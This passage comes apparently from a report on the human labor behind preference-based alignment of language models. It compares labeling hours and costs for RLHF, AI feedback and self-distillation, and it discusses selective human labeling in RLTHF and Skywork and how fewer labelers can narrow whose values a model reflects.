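Updates can cost a lot because preference data goes out of date. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot count the human work behind the leading models.

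If an approach has no entry under checking, people may not have checked its outputs. The SELF-ALIGN paper left human evaluation to future work, which keeps its count of human work low. InstructGPT's labelers rated answers on a seven-point scale and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about issues like invented facts and harmful advice. They also judged toxicity on 1,729 prompts for three models, with and without an instruction to be respectful. If every model answered every prompt both ways, they judged 10,374 answers for toxicity.

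### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a model and updates it three times. If it uses human labels, it collects 20,000 comparisons for the first version, which take 1,000 hours at three minutes each. Each update needs another 10,000 comparisons, or 500 hours, so labeling takes 2,500 hours in total.

Every approach also needs written rules for human labelers, an AI judge or the model itself. This estimate assumes people spend 80 hours writing these rules and 20 hours revising them for each update. People then compare 2,000 answers from each of the four versions with answers from a rival model, which takes 100 hours per version. With AI feedback, they also check 500 of the judge's labels each time, which takes 25 hours. Labelers earn $20 an hour, and the people who write the rules earn $100.

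| Approach | Writing rules | Labels for training | Checking | Total hours | Cost of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO with human labels | 140 | 2,500 | 400 | 3,040 | $72,000 |
| AI feedback | 140 | 0 | 500 | 640 | $24,000 |
| Self-distillation | 140 | 0 | 400 | 540 | $22,000 |

Self-distillation eliminates all 50,000 human comparison labels, but it still needs a little less than a fifth as many hours of human work. It costs about a third as much, because the expensive work of writing rules remains. Checking takes up 74% of its hours, so a developer who skipped it would appear to save far more.

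DPO needs the same number of hours as RLHF here because it uses the same labels. The example leaves out inherited work, computation, vendors' fees and engineers' time. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 price of $0.06 per label, the 50,000 AI labels would add $3,000 to the second row.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

A developer can also let a language model label most of the pairs and ask people about the ones it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft in *RLTHF*. They had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice than the rejected answer.

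A large positive difference suggests that GPT-4o's label follows the general pattern and is probably correct. A large negative one suggests a mistake, so the method automatically reverses the label. People label the pairs in between, starting with those closest to the reversed ones. The reward model then trains on the people's labels and the most reliable AI labels, and the process repeats.

People labeled 6% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR, a dataset for summarizing Reddit posts. With these labels, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o, and 88.0% on TL;DR, compared with 78.8%. The researchers then used the reward models to label the full datasets and trained policies on them with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

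| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The policy trained with selected human labels did slightly better than the one trained entirely on human labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method removed noisy or biased labels. But they took the human labels from existing datasets, so the experiment did not measure how long people would spend on the selected pairs. In the worked example, labeling 7% of the 50,000 comparisons would take 175 hours at three minutes each, but 292 hours if the selected pairs were harder and took five minutes each.

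The gain depended on more than the number of human labels. The full method repeats each human label several times in the training data and discards doubtful AI labels. Over five rounds on HH-RLHF, it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels but without these two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

Skywork's researchers used human labels to guide a much larger AI labeling effort. They began with 40 million public preference pairs, more than 99% of which contained prompts or answers written by language models. People verified a small set. A reward model then predicted their choices, and the software searched for unverified pairs similar to those the model got wrong. Language models labeled these pairs, using similar examples that people had labeled. After eight rounds, the process had produced about a million pairs.

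In the next stage, reward models and language models selected which of the remaining pairs to keep, without human involvement, and 26 million were kept in total. In an early version of the dataset, 290,000 of these selected pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion, but adding 12 million unselected pairs brought no improvement over the starting model.

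The small human contribution made a large difference. In a test of the first round, selection by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human selection raised it by 2.3. Selection by language models guided by similar human-labeled examples produced a gain between the two.

The researchers also relabeled the human-verified pairs by other methods and measured agreement with the original labels.

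| Who relabeled the pairs | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The original annotators had also used language models, so the comparison favors methods that do the same. It therefore does not prove that the combined method judges better than people.

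Their suggested budget of $50,000 doesn't cover everything it includes. The 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each would use all the money, and the several million automatically selected pairs at $0.01 each would cost another $10,000 per million.

### Do fewer labels mean fewer people's values?

The number of labels and the number of people who provide them can vary independently. About 40 contractors answered or ranked roughly 46,000 training prompts for InstructGPT, an average of about 1,150 each. PrivacyAlign used 3,516 annotations, but they came from 599 people. A developer could therefore use the savings from selective labeling to hear from more people.

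Selective labeling can also remove disagreement. Skywork's annotators gave priority to objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better. They judged each pair by guidelines that language models had drafted for it, not by their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. More than 95% of the pairs were in English, and the judgements of fewer than 20 people influenced the selection of all 26 million pairs.

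RLTHF has a similar risk. A label that conflicts with the general pattern may be a mistake, or it may reflect a view that only some people hold. The method can't directly distinguish the two, and it automatically reverses some of these labels.

A small group's preferences can predict those of similar people. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers who had produced no training data to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. These labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did. But both groups came from the same vendors, and more than 96% of the training data was in English. The researchers say that broader groups need further study.

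Adding more labelers would not be enough to make the model's answers represent a minority. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer and 30% a long one, and the training data record this split exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the short answer scores $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ points higher. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under either RLHF or DPO gives the short answer 99.98% of the time.

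Written principles concentrate influence further when only a few researchers choose them, as with SELF-ALIGN. Sun and colleagues recommend involving different communities in writing them, and the time this would take should be counted as human work. If 500 people each spent two hours discussing the principles, the total would be 1,000 hours, the same as labeling 20,000 comparisons at three minutes each.
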